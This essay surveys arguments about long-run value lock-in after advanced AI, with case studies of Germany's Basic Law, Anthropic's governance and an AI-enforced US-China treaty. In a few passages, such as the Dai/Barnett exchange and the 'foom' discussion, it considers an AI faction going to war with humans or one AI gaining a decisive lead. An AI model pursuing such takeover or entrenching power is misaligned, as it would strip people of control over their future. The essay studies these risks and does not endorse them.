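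Longer lives would also give rulers a much stronger reason to secure their power, even if they cared nothing about what happened after their death. Suppose a 50-year-old ruler has a 1% chance of losing power each year and will otherwise die at 80. The ruler can expect about 26 more years in power, and cutting the risk to 0.1% would add only about three and a half. A ruler who never aged could expect 100 years at the higher risk and 1,000 at the lower one.

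MacAskill also expects leaders to want more control during an intelligence explosion, when AI would speed up its own development. New technology might give many people access to biological weapons, or produce ideologies persuasive enough to upset the balance of power. Leaders could justify widespread surveillance as protection against biological weapons and then use it against these ideologies.

People have often tried to entrench their beliefs. MacAskill's examples include Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, which killed about 200,000 of them between 1209 and 1229, and Stalin's purges of 1936 to 1938, which killed around a million people. These cases are better evidence that people want to entrench their beliefs than that they succeed. Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350, but less than two centuries later the Reformation ended the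 Catholic Church's dominance over much of the continent.

Not everyone in power wants things to stay as they are. Karnofsky notes that most present governments see themselves as trying to improve people's lives. But if little were eventually left to improve, more of them might prefer to keep what they had. Stability might also become affordable. Finnveden and colleagues expect a society with advanced AI to be extremely rich, and people who already have nearly everything they want lose little by spending some of their wealth on security. People who always want more resources, and who care about the distant future as much as the present, would want to ensure that most of the resources in space were used well.

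### The difficulty of agreeing

Finnveden and colleagues think disagreement with other powerful groups is a much larger obstacle to lock-in than cost. They speculate that AI could help by enforcing compromises, but the parties would first have to agree on terms.

A dispute between Wei Dai and Matthew Barnett shows why a negotiated settlement could be hard to reach. In a forum discussion of Leonard Dung's paper *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (linked by Leong, 2024), Barnett argued that war is usually costlier and riskier than trade, so even groups with completely different values normally have reason to negotiate. Dai replied with an example in which an AI faction thinks it has a 99% chance of winning a war and the humans think they have a 50% chance. Together they expect to win 149% of what there is to divide, so no division can satisfy both unless they think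 a war would destroy at least about a third of it.

The same arithmetic applies to two governments negotiating a permanent settlement. Permanence may make agreement harder, since a side that overrates its prospects can't accept a modest share now and expect to bargain for more later. But it would also make an AI-enforced promise more valuable to the weaker side, which would otherwise have to worry that the stronger side might break it.

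Lock-in could happen even if rival groups fail to agree. If they left for different parts of space, they could make global coordination permanently impossible, though one set of values would then be less likely to govern everything.

### Takeover and competition

Robin Hanson accepts that the future could be very large and matters a great deal, but rejects much of MacAskill's account of how values might become fixed. In his Overcoming Bias post on MacAskill's 2022 book, Hanson argues that the book confuses two processes. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and stops everyone else from deviating. In the other, nobody takes over, but competition in a stable universe eventually makes the "fittest" values the most common.

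This distinction matters to anyone who hopes to influence the result, because the outcome of a takeover would depend heavily on who won and what they valued, while competition might lead to much the same values whoever was ahead at the start. If a well-informed observer could already predict those values, competition would not count as lock-in under the 2022 paper's definition, because it would remove little uncertainty.

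Hanson thinks immortality is far from enough for a takeover. Until recently, people thought that individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete with one another all the time. Hanson finds only one route in MacAskill's book remotely adequate: "foom", in which a single AI rapidly becomes far more capable than the rest of the world. He has long doubted that this will happen. Barnett argues that the ability needed to take over the world rises as technology improves; for example, inventing a gun doesn't make you very powerful if other people can have guns too.

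In his 2025 essay, MacAskill answers this question more fully than in his book. He argues that even a small lead could become decisive if AI capability grew faster and faster. A country one year ahead of its rival would be twice as capable if capability doubled every year, but about 4,000 times as capable if it doubled every month. Karnofsky similarly suggested that being a few months ahead could amount to a lead of several centuries.

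The disagreement between Hanson and MacAskill therefore depends partly on how fast AI will improve and partly on how quickly rivals can catch up by copying, buying or stealing what the leader has. Fast progress makes a one-year lead enormous, but it doesn't show that anyone will have one. Finnveden and colleagues avoid the dispute by assuming that the great powers reach an agreement, but they leave open how likely that is.

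Hanson adds that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would face competition from aliens in about a billion years, though this matters only for lock-in that would otherwise last that long.

#### Can people keep their values out of the competition?

If nobody takes over, people who care only about gaining power might gradually displace everyone else. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to avoid this in *Decoupling deliberation from competition*. Suppose two people disagree about what the future should be like, and each has an aligned AI that earns money, fights if necessary and keeps its owner safe. The owners can take as long as they like to decide what they want, and then tell their AIs how to use the resources the AIs have gathered. Someone who wants a quiet life doesn't have to lose to someone who loves conquest, because both can have AIs that compete equally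 hard.

This is the best reply to the claim that competition will always determine values, but it depends on very good alignment. Tomasik notes that rival AI systems may face pressure to improve themselves quickly, even if this makes their goals less secure. A cautious owner who checked every new version of an AI might fall behind a reckless one who didn't. The reckless owner's values might not survive either, so the eventual winner could have values that neither owner wanted.

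Christiano also had doubts about the proposal. Persuasion is partly a way of thinking and partly a way of competing, since people need to hear other views but may also manipulate one another. Competition also does some good by limiting the influence of groups that reason badly. A commenter on the post saw little empirical support for the fear that groups protected from competition would commonly go permanently wrong.

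Christiano's proposal would help keep people's values open to change, but it would make the distribution of power more fixed, because each group's share of the world's resources would depend less on what it came to believe. That could be better than a world where the most aggressive win, but whoever was powerful when the arrangement began would have a large and lasting advantage.

#### Drift between groups

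Hanson also argues that a society's values can change even if no individual's do, because some people gain influence and others lose it. Tomasik quotes him as accepting that designers might be able to build AI systems whose values are small, separate and well protected. Hanson still expects the mix of values to drift through shifts in influence and competition. He thinks people may one day be able to coordinate to stop value drift but doubts that they are close to it.

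In 2014 Christiano gave a reason to expect less of this drift. Much new wealth now goes to workers, whose values the owners of capital don't control. If machines did the work and shared their owners' values, someone who began with 1% of the world's resources might expect to keep about 1% as the economy grew. Tomasik objects that investments do better or worse by chance, and that wars and revolutions can redistribute wealth. Coalitions may also target particular groups, as when weaker countries unite against a dominant one. Christiano conceded that shares would stay the same only on average, and said he didn't think the argument was very likely to be true.

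But chance alone could lead to lock-in. Suppose one group has 10 units of wealth and another has 90, and they keep making fair bets of one unit each. Neither group's expected share changes, but one of them will eventually lose everything, after 900 bets on average. The smaller group has a 10% chance of ending up with all 100 units. Real groups can limit their bets or recover from losses, so this need not happen. The example shows only that random drift won't necessarily keep the future open forever.

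### Do powerful groups last?

In the same 2024 discussion, Ryan Greenblatt suggested that immortal groups and digital minds could give people more control over values than they have had before, and pointed to the 2022 paper. Barnett objects to treating future groups as "immortal", in the sense that they would never change, die or decay and would keep a steady level of power for a very long time. Barnett thinks civilisation has never had much central control over its culture, and that cultural and evolutionary forces could still change values a great deal even if people solve alignment.

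Barnett accepts that AGI could make some forms of lock-in more likely, and considers some of them likely. However, Barnett finds it "plausible but unlikely" that a strong form will occur soon after human labour becomes obsolete. Barnett also leans against delaying AI for a century of alignment research, partly because the resulting restrictions might cause society to decay.

That worry comes from Hanson's *Will World Government Rot?*. As programmers add features to software and adapt it to new machines, its parts become more dependent on one another, and each further change is harder to make. Programmers can tidy the code for a while, but they eventually replace almost every large system. Legal systems also grow more complicated and harder to change, although reformers can sometimes simplify them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law. Older companies grow more slowly than young ones,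 but industries with many competing firms seem to keep growing and innovating. Hanson asks whether a world government would be more like such an industry or a single ageing firm, and suggests that a very simple system with few connections between its parts might decay less.

Finnveden and colleagues' main answer is that an institution could go back to earlier copies of its AI systems and have them supervise the current ones. This works well against damage to the AI systems themselves, but less well against the decay Hanson describes, which comes largely from adapting to new conditions. For example, a perfect copy of an old program may be useless on a new machine. An institution could largely avoid this problem by halting technological change, but it would find that harder if it wanted progress as well as permanence.

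Institutions may also survive despite decaying. Hanson cites evidence that a company's risk of dying doesn't depend on its age, even though older companies grow more slowly. When a company does fail because it has become inefficient, it is usually because its customers or investors can go elsewhere. A world government would have no rival for people to turn to, so it might govern badly for a very long time. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson calls a world government "pretty likely eventually" and says the most worrying case is one that is competent but has bad values.

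Although partly a sceptic about lock-in, Hanson thinks a power strong enough to limit competition between countries, or to give humanity centuries to reflect in safety, could fix values prematurely. Competition might also make values converge in the long run, but Hanson expects this to happen much faster under central regulation. If Hanson is right, efforts to prevent a bad lock-in could raise the chance of lock-in of some kind.

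### Is society becoming more rigid?

Eric Schliesser, in the Crooked Timber discussion of MacAskill's book, calls three claims contentious: that society is relatively plastic today, that people can shape its future values, and that history shows early plasticity followed by rigidity. The first two are distinct, because values could be changing quickly without anyone being able to steer them, as Barnett's view of culture would suggest. Rapid change is therefore poor evidence that society is easy to shape.

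The supposed pattern of later rigidity has obvious exceptions, because some value systems have changed even after having centuries to become rigid. Tomasik points out that medieval European peasants might be horrified by modern attitudes to sex, religion and the equality of women, and that early Christians would probably regard much of today's liberal Christianity as heresy.

MacAskill's later essay depends less on the historical pattern. He accepts that civilisation has been in constant flux but compares it to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but still leaves the ball in one slot. The analogy is a good answer to anyone who thinks past change proves that change will continue, but it isn't evidence that society will settle. We know how roulette ends because people have watched many games, whereas nobody has watched a civilisation reach a permanent state. The case for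 lock-in therefore has to rest on MacAskill's claim that technology will remove the main causes of past change, such as death and imperfect control over the next generation.

Even if values eventually settle, they may change beyond recognition first. Tomasik imagines a mammal 50 million years ago that notices its relatives' tails getting longer and predicts that the trend will continue forever. He thinks growing compassion among humans could be just as temporary. He also finds it suspicious that, after billions of years of life, people in the 21st century would be the ones whose values last.

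That is a reasonable starting point, but specific evidence can outweigh it. If lock-in requires AGI, the generation that first builds AGI has an opportunity that no earlier generation had, though it would still have to use that opportunity. Tomasik concludes that it is very unclear how likely lasting goal preservation is, but he leans towards thinking it would be hard.

### What if everyone who reflects comes to agree?

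Reflection could make lock-in less likely and still leave the future predictable. Finnveden and colleagues mention two reasons why institutions that took philosophy seriously might end up behaving alike. One is that there might be objective moral truths for them to discover. The other is Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds, the idea that if the universe contains many distant beings who reason as we do, our choices are evidence about theirs, so we and they may each have reason to act on a compromise between everyone's values.

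Even if one of these ideas is right, convergence would require the people in power to do the reflecting. Suppose there is a 70% chance that reflective societies converge, and a 60% chance that the people who control the future reflect enough to do so. If these are independent, the chance that convergence decides the outcome is only 42%. A dictator who never hears an opposing argument, or believers who have made their faith impossible to revise, could prevent convergence even if there were a moral truth to discover.

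Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has had much influence on how values have changed so far, which also counts against convergence through reflection. If culture drifts regardless of argument, moral convergence is less likely, and if competition or reflection always produces the same values, drift can't continue forever. Any one of these objections to lock-in might be right, but they can't all be true together, so a reader shouldn't lower the probability of lock-in separately for each.

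### Estimates and dates

MacAskill's 2025 essay gives one of the few numerical estimates. He expects the variance in the value of the future, which measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread around their average, to fall by about a third this century. He expects most of that reduction to come from events other than human extinction or AI taking power from humans. The estimate is his own judgement, and he says he isn't confident that the events he describes will occur.

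A one-third fall in expected variance doesn't necessarily mean a one-in-three chance of lock-in. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability, so that the variance is 2,500. If there were a one-third chance that events this century settle the outcome completely and a two-thirds chance that they change nothing, the expected variance would fall to about 1,667. It would fall by about the same amount if this century were certain to shift the chance of the good future to either 79% or 21%, with each shift equally likely. In that case the odds would have changed a great deal by 2100, but the outcome would not be fully settled.

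MacAskill assumes that AGI is likely to arrive this century. He cited forecasts from Metaculus, a prediction website, of a 77% chance by 2045 and 90% by 2100. Some researchers expect it much sooner. In an interview with Hannah Fry, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50%. Legg means an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He expects full AGI, which would also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later.

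Full AGI is closer than minimal AGI to what the 2022 paper assumes, but the date of its arrival matters less than one might expect. Suppose extreme stability becomes feasible in 2035, a few years after full AGI at the early end of Legg's timetable, or not until 2045. With a fixed yearly chance of lock-in from then on, the chance that it happens by 2100 would be:

| Yearly chance | Feasible from 2035 | Feasible from 2045 |
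|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 6.3% | 5.4% |
| 1% | 48% | 42% |

A tenfold change in the yearly chance of lock-in affects the overall likelihood far more than a ten-year delay, which makes little difference. Nobody has a good way to measure the yearly chance, because it depends on who gains power, what they want and whether their rivals can stop them.

The annual chance of lock-in probably wouldn't be constant. Most of MacAskill's reasons for concern apply especially to the years around an intelligence explosion, when leads could grow quickly and leaders would have the most to fear. If the chance were 2% a year from 2035 to 2045 and 0.1% a year afterwards, the total by 2100 would be about 23%, and the first ten years would account for most of it.

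## How should a proposed permanent arrangement be judged?

If lock-in is most likely in the years around an intelligence explosion, governments may have to accept or reject permanent arrangements quickly. They would have to judge each proposal on its merits, but some arguments apply to any permanent arrangement.

### For and against permanence

The main argument against permanence is that people have often been confident and wrong about what is good. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill points out that writers since Plato have described ideal societies that now look dystopian. He expects that any utopia we designed today would look abhorrent to more enlightened descendants. In a society that can change, a moral mistake lasts until enough people notice it and act, but if an AI-run institution enforced the mistake, people might be unable to correct it even after noticing it.

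Some protections, however, are worth little unless they never lapse. Suppose a ban on a civilisation-ending weapon works perfectly in 99 years out of every hundred, and in the remaining year there is a 1% chance that somebody uses the weapon. Over 10,000 years, the chance of at least one use is about 63%.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it might be good to enshrine some basic human rights for a very long time. They add that some stability may be necessary to prevent anyone from ever locking in bad values. The second point should matter even to people who dislike permanence, because a society that keeps every option open could still become a permanent dictatorship.

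How long a society should wait before locking in its values depends on how dangerous waiting is. Suppose, leaving extinction aside, that a society's values are 80% likely to be right, and that locking them in produces a future worth 100 if they are right and nothing if they are wrong. Locking them in now is worth 80 on average. After a century of reflection the society would be 95% likely to be right, but during that century somebody else might lock in something worthless. Waiting is better if that risk is below 1 − 80/95, or about 16%. If the society is overconfident and its current values are only 50% likely to be right, waiting is better up to a risk of about 47%.

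### Leaving some routes to change

A society could also reduce the danger of waiting by making only a few protections permanent. Finnveden and colleagues describe a middle position, an institution that can change only through a few processes that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection.

The founders of such an institution would still have to decide whether voters could abolish voting. If they could, one bad election might lead to permanent tyranny. If they couldn't, the founders would have locked in at least one of their own values.

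Moral reflection is harder to protect, because the methods that prevent unwanted drift also prevent people and AI systems from learning. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards could suppress changes that come from reflection, though they hope many institutions would welcome such changes. If an institution replaces its judges with fresh copies whenever they change their minds, it can never benefit from their reasons. It would need a rule for accepting new views, such as adopting a change the judges recommend if citizens approve it in two votes ten years apart.

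Toby Ord's "long reflection" is the most ambitious version of this idea. *What is existential security?* lists the three phases of his strategy for humanity: reaching existential security, the long reflection, and achieving our potential. People would first reduce existential risk to a very low level, then work out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible with the resources of space. Proposed lengths for the reflection range from centuries to a million years, according to the wiki entry *long reflection*.

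Finnveden and colleagues note that gradually making society more stable might look much like a long reflection if everyone took part in decisions. But a small group in power could follow the same steps, and then only its members' conclusions would count.

A long reflection would also require much enforcement, because somebody would have to stop impatient groups from seizing power or claiming the stars before the discussion ended. If the reflection lasted a million years, the institution protecting it would have to be as durable as any permanent dictatorship, and its officials might not want to give up power at the end.

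*Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) suggests that once aligned human-level AI exists, the leading country could start by inviting representatives of every country to spend a month writing a constitution. If a month wasn't enough, they could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then renegotiate it. The process might take months with AI advisers, or thousands of years if people wanted to do all the thinking themselves.

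One commenter, Jacob Watts, objected that this describes a world gradually sliding into lock-in, first for a month and then for a year. The risk is real, but a temporary constitution ends unless people renew it. This default protects them only if the officials who benefit from the constitution don't control the renewal.

### Exploratory values and their critics

Wide agreement is weak evidence that a value deserves to be made permanent. In many past societies, nearly everyone accepted slavery or thought rulers should punish heresy. Even if a generation makes permanent only the values that nearly everyone shares, its choices may look parochial to the next.

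MacAskill thinks that if lock-in is going to happen anyway, we should push for values that help people find their mistakes. In a passage from his 2022 book, quoted in Schliesser (2023), *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, he describes these values as "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory". He thinks it would be better still to remove the risk of value lock-in in a way everyone could see. This would avoid entrenching flawed values, and nobody would need to rush to lock in their own values first.

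A writer in Prospect agreed with the emphasis on broad principles and dispositions, such as reason, reflection and empathy, over any particular political, sexual or religious morality. The broad principles could turn out to be parochial too, but a society that keeps questioning its principles is more likely to discover this than one that has fixed a detailed moral code.

Schliesser's political objection is that MacAskill and his movement presume to act as partial legislators for humanity, although neither living nor future people have authorised them. He also distinguishes wanting a variety of values to avoid early lock-in from accepting that people disagree deeply and will go on doing so. Accepting such disagreement would mean tolerating closed-minded people and those who don't want to take moral risks. Schliesser draws on the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, who argued that people's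 basic interest is in not having to take part in ends they find repugnant. If reformers ignore this interest, Schliesser expects indignation and political resistance.

Some people would have good reason to object to any plan that made everyone take part in moral exploration. For example, members of a traditional religious community may believe that they already know the truth and owe it to their children to pass it on. They might more easily accept a permanent right to leave one's community than a permanent duty to question its beliefs. People would still disagree about what children should learn, because a right to leave is of little use to someone who has never heard of an alternative.

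The objection to legislating for the future is less helpful in deciding how to respond to groups that want to impose their own values forever, because refusing to legislate doesn't stop them.

### The treatment of AI minds

Even an arrangement with good goals could do great harm through the way it enforces them. Finnveden and colleagues say that frequently resetting AI systems, and some ways of testing them, would raise severe ethical problems if done to human minds. Because AI systems might also matter morally, the paper raises the question of whether an institution of this kind would be a moral catastrophe, but does not try to settle it.

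A thought experiment illustrates how much testers could learn about a digital mind if they had access to any number of copies of a person. They could hold thousands of separate conversations, make some of them highly stressful, give some copies drugs or alter their simulated brain chemistry, and leave others in an artificial environment for years. These tests would probably reveal a lot about the person's goals, but they would be monstrous if the copies could suffer.

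Finnveden and colleagues reply that what harms an AI could be very different from what harms a human, and that designers may be able to build systems that resets and tests don't harm. They add that unscrupulous people might use these methods anyway, so it is worth knowing whether the methods would work.

Both points seem right, but the scale makes even a small doubt serious. If an institution ran 80 billion AI systems and reset each of them every day, it would perform about 29 trillion resets a year. If each reset had a one-in-a-million chance of being as bad as a human death, the expected harm would equal about 29 million deaths a year, around half the number of people who now die annually.

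Resets would also destroy some of the evidence, because an AI that loses its memory every evening can't describe what years of such treatment are like. If its makers designed it to approve of the treatment, its approval would be little evidence that the treatment is acceptable. To correct a mistake about AI suffering, an institution would therefore need investigators who could examine the systems independently, and a way to change the rules in response to their findings.

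### Six questions to ask

Finnveden and colleagues do not offer a checklist for judging proposals. But one can derive six questions from their definition of lock-in, their account of how institutions last, and their warning about badly chosen, inflexible values:

1. **What does the arrangement fix?** It might fix a ruler, a procedure, a border or a moral belief.
2. **How does it change the range of likely long-run outcomes?** It matters both how many outcomes it removes and whether those were good or bad.
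3. **Which disturbances can it survive?** These include war, rebellion, the death of leaders, new technology, faults in AI systems and changes of mind.
4. **Who can still alter it, and would they want to?** A power that its holder will never use doesn't make an arrangement flexible.
5. **How long is it likely to last?** An arrangement with no end date may still collapse within a decade.
6. **What would people lose if it proved mistaken?** This includes whether they could discover the mistake and recover from it.

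The answers don't combine into a score, because somebody still has to decide what is valuable. But they can show that a supposedly permanent arrangement is easy to undo, or that a modest one would be very hard to escape.

### The German Basic Law

Article 79(3) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, forbids certain amendments. Parliament may not change the principles that protect human dignity and make Germany a democratic and social federal state. It also may not abolish the division of the country into states or their basic role in making laws. Parliament can amend most other provisions with a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

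The drafters had seen a legislature give up democracy. In 1933 the Reichstag voted, by the two-thirds majority required for a constitutional amendment, to let Hitler's cabinet make laws that departed from the constitution. The authorities had kept the Communist deputies out, and Nazi paramilitaries were in the building. Article 79(3) removes the legal route to dictatorship, but it could not by itself have stopped people who were willing to arrest their opponents.

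The clause leaves open most of what German voters care about, from taxes to foreign policy. It protects a few principles against elected politicians, as long as the Constitutional Court strikes down unlawful amendments and the government obeys, but not against an invasion or a successful coup. The Basic Law has lasted 77 years, several times the average for national constitutions, but its adoption in 1949 would hardly have changed an informed observer's forecast for the next million years. The clause is therefore not lock-in under the 2022 definition, even though its wording is absolute.

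Article 146 may also offer a way to abandon the protected principles. It provides that the Basic Law will cease to apply when a constitution that the German people have freely adopted comes into force. Lawyers disagree about whether the new constitution could drop those principles.

The clause's protection of the federal states is more likely to prove mistaken than its protection of human dignity. A later generation might reasonably prefer a more centralised country. Judges can apply a term as broad as "dignity" to new cases, but they would find it hard to interpret a requirement for states as allowing a country without them. Still, being stuck with federalism seems a modest harm compared with the danger the drafters wanted to prevent.

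### Control of Anthropic

Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, filed to go public in October 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes the company's sale of shares the following month. Anthropic's control structure fixes who makes decisions but leaves open most of what they will decide.

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how voting power is divided at Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share that lets it elect a majority of the board. The trust has no end date, but its power can be amended. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds another special share, with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Issuing new stock can't dilute that percentage. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same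 proportions as the public shareholders' votes.

These rules protect the company's leadership from impatient investors and hostile takeovers, but not from bankruptcy, a better competitor or a new law. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The trust's priorities could therefore drift even if its powers stayed the same.

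It is harder to tell who could alter the arrangement. On Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Shortly before the filing, loops noted that the agreement governing the trust was not public, and presumed that it let some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. To judge properly how secure the trust is, outsiders would need to know those terms and whether the people who can overrule it would want to.

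The special share held by Anthropic's founders disappears after the company has had fewer than three of its seven founders for 90 days. If each founder had an independent 5% chance of leaving every year, the five departures needed would take about 22 years on average. The founders' control could last much longer if medicine stopped people from ageing. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, so the end of the founders' control would strengthen the trust, which has no end date.

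For an ordinary company, a mistake in this structure would mostly harm investors, employees and customers, who could go elsewhere. A mistake would matter much more if Anthropic's AI gave it a large and lasting lead over everyone else, because company rules that were never meant to settle the long-term future could then help determine who settles it.

### A treaty enforced by AI

Suppose the United States and China agree to divide the resources of space equally and jointly build AI systems to enforce the division forever. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an argument for making such a deal early. In its example, each country controls 10 units of resources and has a 50% chance of becoming dominant. The winner would end up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1.

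If each country cares about the order of magnitude of what it controls, its benefit from x units is log x. The gamble is then worth only as much to it as a guaranteed

√(10,000 × 1) = 100 units

while an equal split would give it 5,000. But once either side thinks it has more than about a 92% chance of winning, it will prefer to gamble. Waiting for more information could therefore make an equal deal impossible. The argument depends on how the countries value resources. A government that valued every unit equally would be almost indifferent, since the gamble is worth 5,000.5 units on average.

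The treaty between the United States and China would fix a division of resources and leave each side's values free to change. It would prevent either country from taking everything, but it would do so by shutting out everyone else, about four-fifths of the world's people. The paper's basic case for early deals is that all the parties benefit and nobody else is hurt. That may be true if the alternative is world domination by one country, but not if the world would otherwise have reached a broader agreement.

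The treaty could survive changes of government and most attempts to cheat, but perhaps not a flaw that all the enforcing systems shared. Its flexibility would depend on how the two sides wrote it. If they could change it by mutual consent, they could correct a mistake that hurt them both, but would have little reason to correct one that hurt only outsiders.

The paper mentions an expiry date as one way to make such a deal more modest. However, a country that expected to be stronger when the treaty expired could wait until then. An agreement could instead end when a condition is met. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose halting dangerous AI development only until it can proceed without catastrophic risks. Such an agreement can end when it has served its purpose, but much depends on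 who decides that the condition has been met.

The EA Forum summary of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026) recommends ways to void deals that were clearly misconceived from the start. Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested in reply that the parties could agree only on general principles and trust wiser people in the future to interpret them fairly. This would make the deal less dependent on what the parties happened to know when they made it, but it would give great power to whoever chose the interpreters.

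The summary also proposes a cap on the share of future resources that anyone can stake. If the two countries divided only a tenth of the reachable stars, a mistake in the treaty would affect only that tenth, and people who knew more could decide about the rest. But the countries could still fight over the other nine-tenths.

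## How should lock-in affect the choice of which futures to work for?

Someone who can judge a proposed permanent arrangement still has to decide whether to work on such arrangements, since the same money and effort could reduce poverty today or help prevent human extinction. This choice matters particularly to longtermists, who think improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. Many of them focus on preventing extinction because they doubt that anything else they do now will make a difference in a million years.

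### The wash-out objection

MacAskill wrote his Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence in reply to the objection that the effects of our actions "wash out" over time. If reformers improve a country's courts, a later government may undo the reform, or another generation might have made the same improvement anyway. Either way, the reformers eventually make no difference. Extinction seems to be an exception because nobody can reverse it.

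Some evidence supports the objection. Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, points out that forecasts become less accurate as people look further ahead, and cites a study that concluded long-term forecasts did worse than random guesses. Nobody seems to have a set of forecasts that could be used to measure accuracy over more than a century.

Tarsney thinks ordinary people could do a great deal for the distant future if they knew what to do, and that they are limited mainly by ignorance rather than lack of power. Someone who knew the chances of every result of every action could write a book of precise instructions for the world's leaders, and could include new mathematical theorems and surprising, accurate predictions to convince them to follow it.

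### Significance, persistence and contingency

To estimate how much good an event does in the long run, MacAskill multiplies three factors. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, define them for any feature of the world, such as a law. If the feature lasts T years, and the event adds ΔT years to its duration and ΔV to its total value, then:

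- **Significance** is ΔV/ΔT, the average value of each added year.
- **Persistence** is T.
- **Contingency** is ΔT/T, the share of the duration that depends on the event.

The product is ΔV, the value the event adds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a constitution protects religious freedom for 1,000 years, and that this protection is worth 1 unit a year. If its founders had failed, others would have introduced the same protection 200 years later. The founders are therefore responsible for only 200 of the 1,000 years, so contingency is 0.2 and they added 1 × 1,000 × 0.2 = 200 units.

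MacAskill and colleagues warn against multiplying the averages of the factors. Suppose a reform produces 1 unit of value a year and is equally likely to be one of two kinds. The first kind lasts ten years and would never have happened otherwise, so bringing it about is worth 10 units. The second lasts a million years but was going to happen anyway, so bringing it about is worth nothing. The average is 5 units, but multiplying the average persistence by the average contingency would give about 250,000. This mistake is easy to make about lock-in, since a value may last a very long time even though nearly every society would eventually have adopted it, in which case nobody made much difference to it.

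Plant (2023), in a review of William MacAskill's *What We Owe The Future*, objects that none of the book's historical examples convincingly meets all three criteria. The longest example is the abolition of slavery, which MacAskill thinks might not have happened without the early abolitionists. Plant finds it hard to believe that nobody else would have ended slavery, and considers 300 years a generous estimate of how much sooner it ended because of them. That would be a magnificent achievement, but it would not show that anyone can influence the world a million years from now.

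Plant also suspects that it is special pleading to claim that AGI makes our time different. Even if AGI does make lock-in newly possible, nobody has a record of successes to learn from.

### Ord's curve

Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* represents the future as a curve showing how much value humanity produces each year. The area under the curve is the total value of the future. If humanity lasts τ years and produces v̄ units of value in an average year, the total is v̄τ. The value of an action is the area under the curve with the action minus the area without it.

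Ord analyses four simple ways to change the curve. For the first two, he assumes that the end comes at a fixed date. In the formulas, v₀ is the yearly value today and vₑ is the yearly value at the end.

| Change | Effect | Value added |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Everything happens d years earlier | (vₑ − v₀)d |
| Speed-up | Progress is g times as fast | (vₑ − v̄)(1 − 1/g)τ |
| Gain | Every year is better by a fixed amount a | aτ |
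| Enhancement | Every year is g times as good | (g − 1)v̄τ |

Suppose humanity lasts a million years, and the value of each year is 1 unit today, 10 units on average and 10 units in the final year. Advancing all progress by a year would then add about 9 units. A permanent gain of 0.1 units a year or a permanent enhancement of 1% would each add 100,000 units. The value of an advancement doesn't grow with the length of the future, because its main effect is to replace one year like today with one more year like the final one.

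If the end also comes a year earlier, perhaps because people invent a fatal technology sooner, the advancement loses 1 unit instead, because humanity reaches all the same stages but has one year less.

Reducing a near-term risk of extinction has the same effect on expected value as an enhancement. For example, raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% increases the expected value of the future by 1.25%. An enhancement that made every future year 1.25% better would be worth just as much.

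It is hard to find an enhancement that would never have happened otherwise. A scientist who makes a discovery, for example, usually makes it only somewhat earlier than somebody else would have. Ord thinks this is a serious problem for many proposed enhancements, and that lock-in may be the best answer. If humanity's guiding values will become fixed at some point, improving them before then could have a permanent effect. Preventing extinction meets this requirement much more easily, because nobody would be left to undo an extinction.

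### Tarsney's model

Tarsney compares spending $1 million on reducing existential risk with spending it on public health work in poor countries, which would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. In this comparison, 10,000 healthy years count as one unit of value, so the health work is worth 1.

For the other option, Tarsney deliberately chooses pessimistic figures. If all of humanity worked on nothing but survival for a thousand years, it could surely raise its chance of surviving by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, so it raises the chance by

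p = 0.01 × 2 × 10⁻¹² = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴

Later events can cancel this effect in two ways. Another catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the money saved, or a new civilisation might have appeared even if humanity had died out. If such events happen at a constant rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e⁻ʳᵗ.

Suppose first that people stay on Earth and produce a constant value of v each year. Over a long enough period, the expected value of the $1 million is about

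p × v / r

With v at 600,000 units a year, roughly today's level, reducing existential risk beats the health work only if r is below about one in 83 million a year. Tarsney considers this condition very demanding.

The result changes if people settle the stars. If a civilisation spreads in all directions at a steady speed, the number of stars it reaches grows roughly with the cube of time. Tarsney assumes that it spreads at a tenth of the speed of light and averages 300 million people per star. Under these assumptions, reducing existential risk is better if r is below about one in 7,400 a year.

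In this version, the value depends heavily on r, the rate of nullifying events. The integral of t³e⁻ʳᵗ over all time is 6/r⁴, so a rate ten times lower can make the effect 10,000 times as valuable. The $1 million is worth about 3 units if a nullifying event happens every 10,000 years on average, but about 33,000 if one happens every 100,000 years, with nearly all of that value coming from the next million years or so.

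The model also applies to improving values or institutions. Tarsney suspects that this is usually a worse choice than preventing extinction, because later generations could easily undo the improvements, or make the same ones even if we fail.

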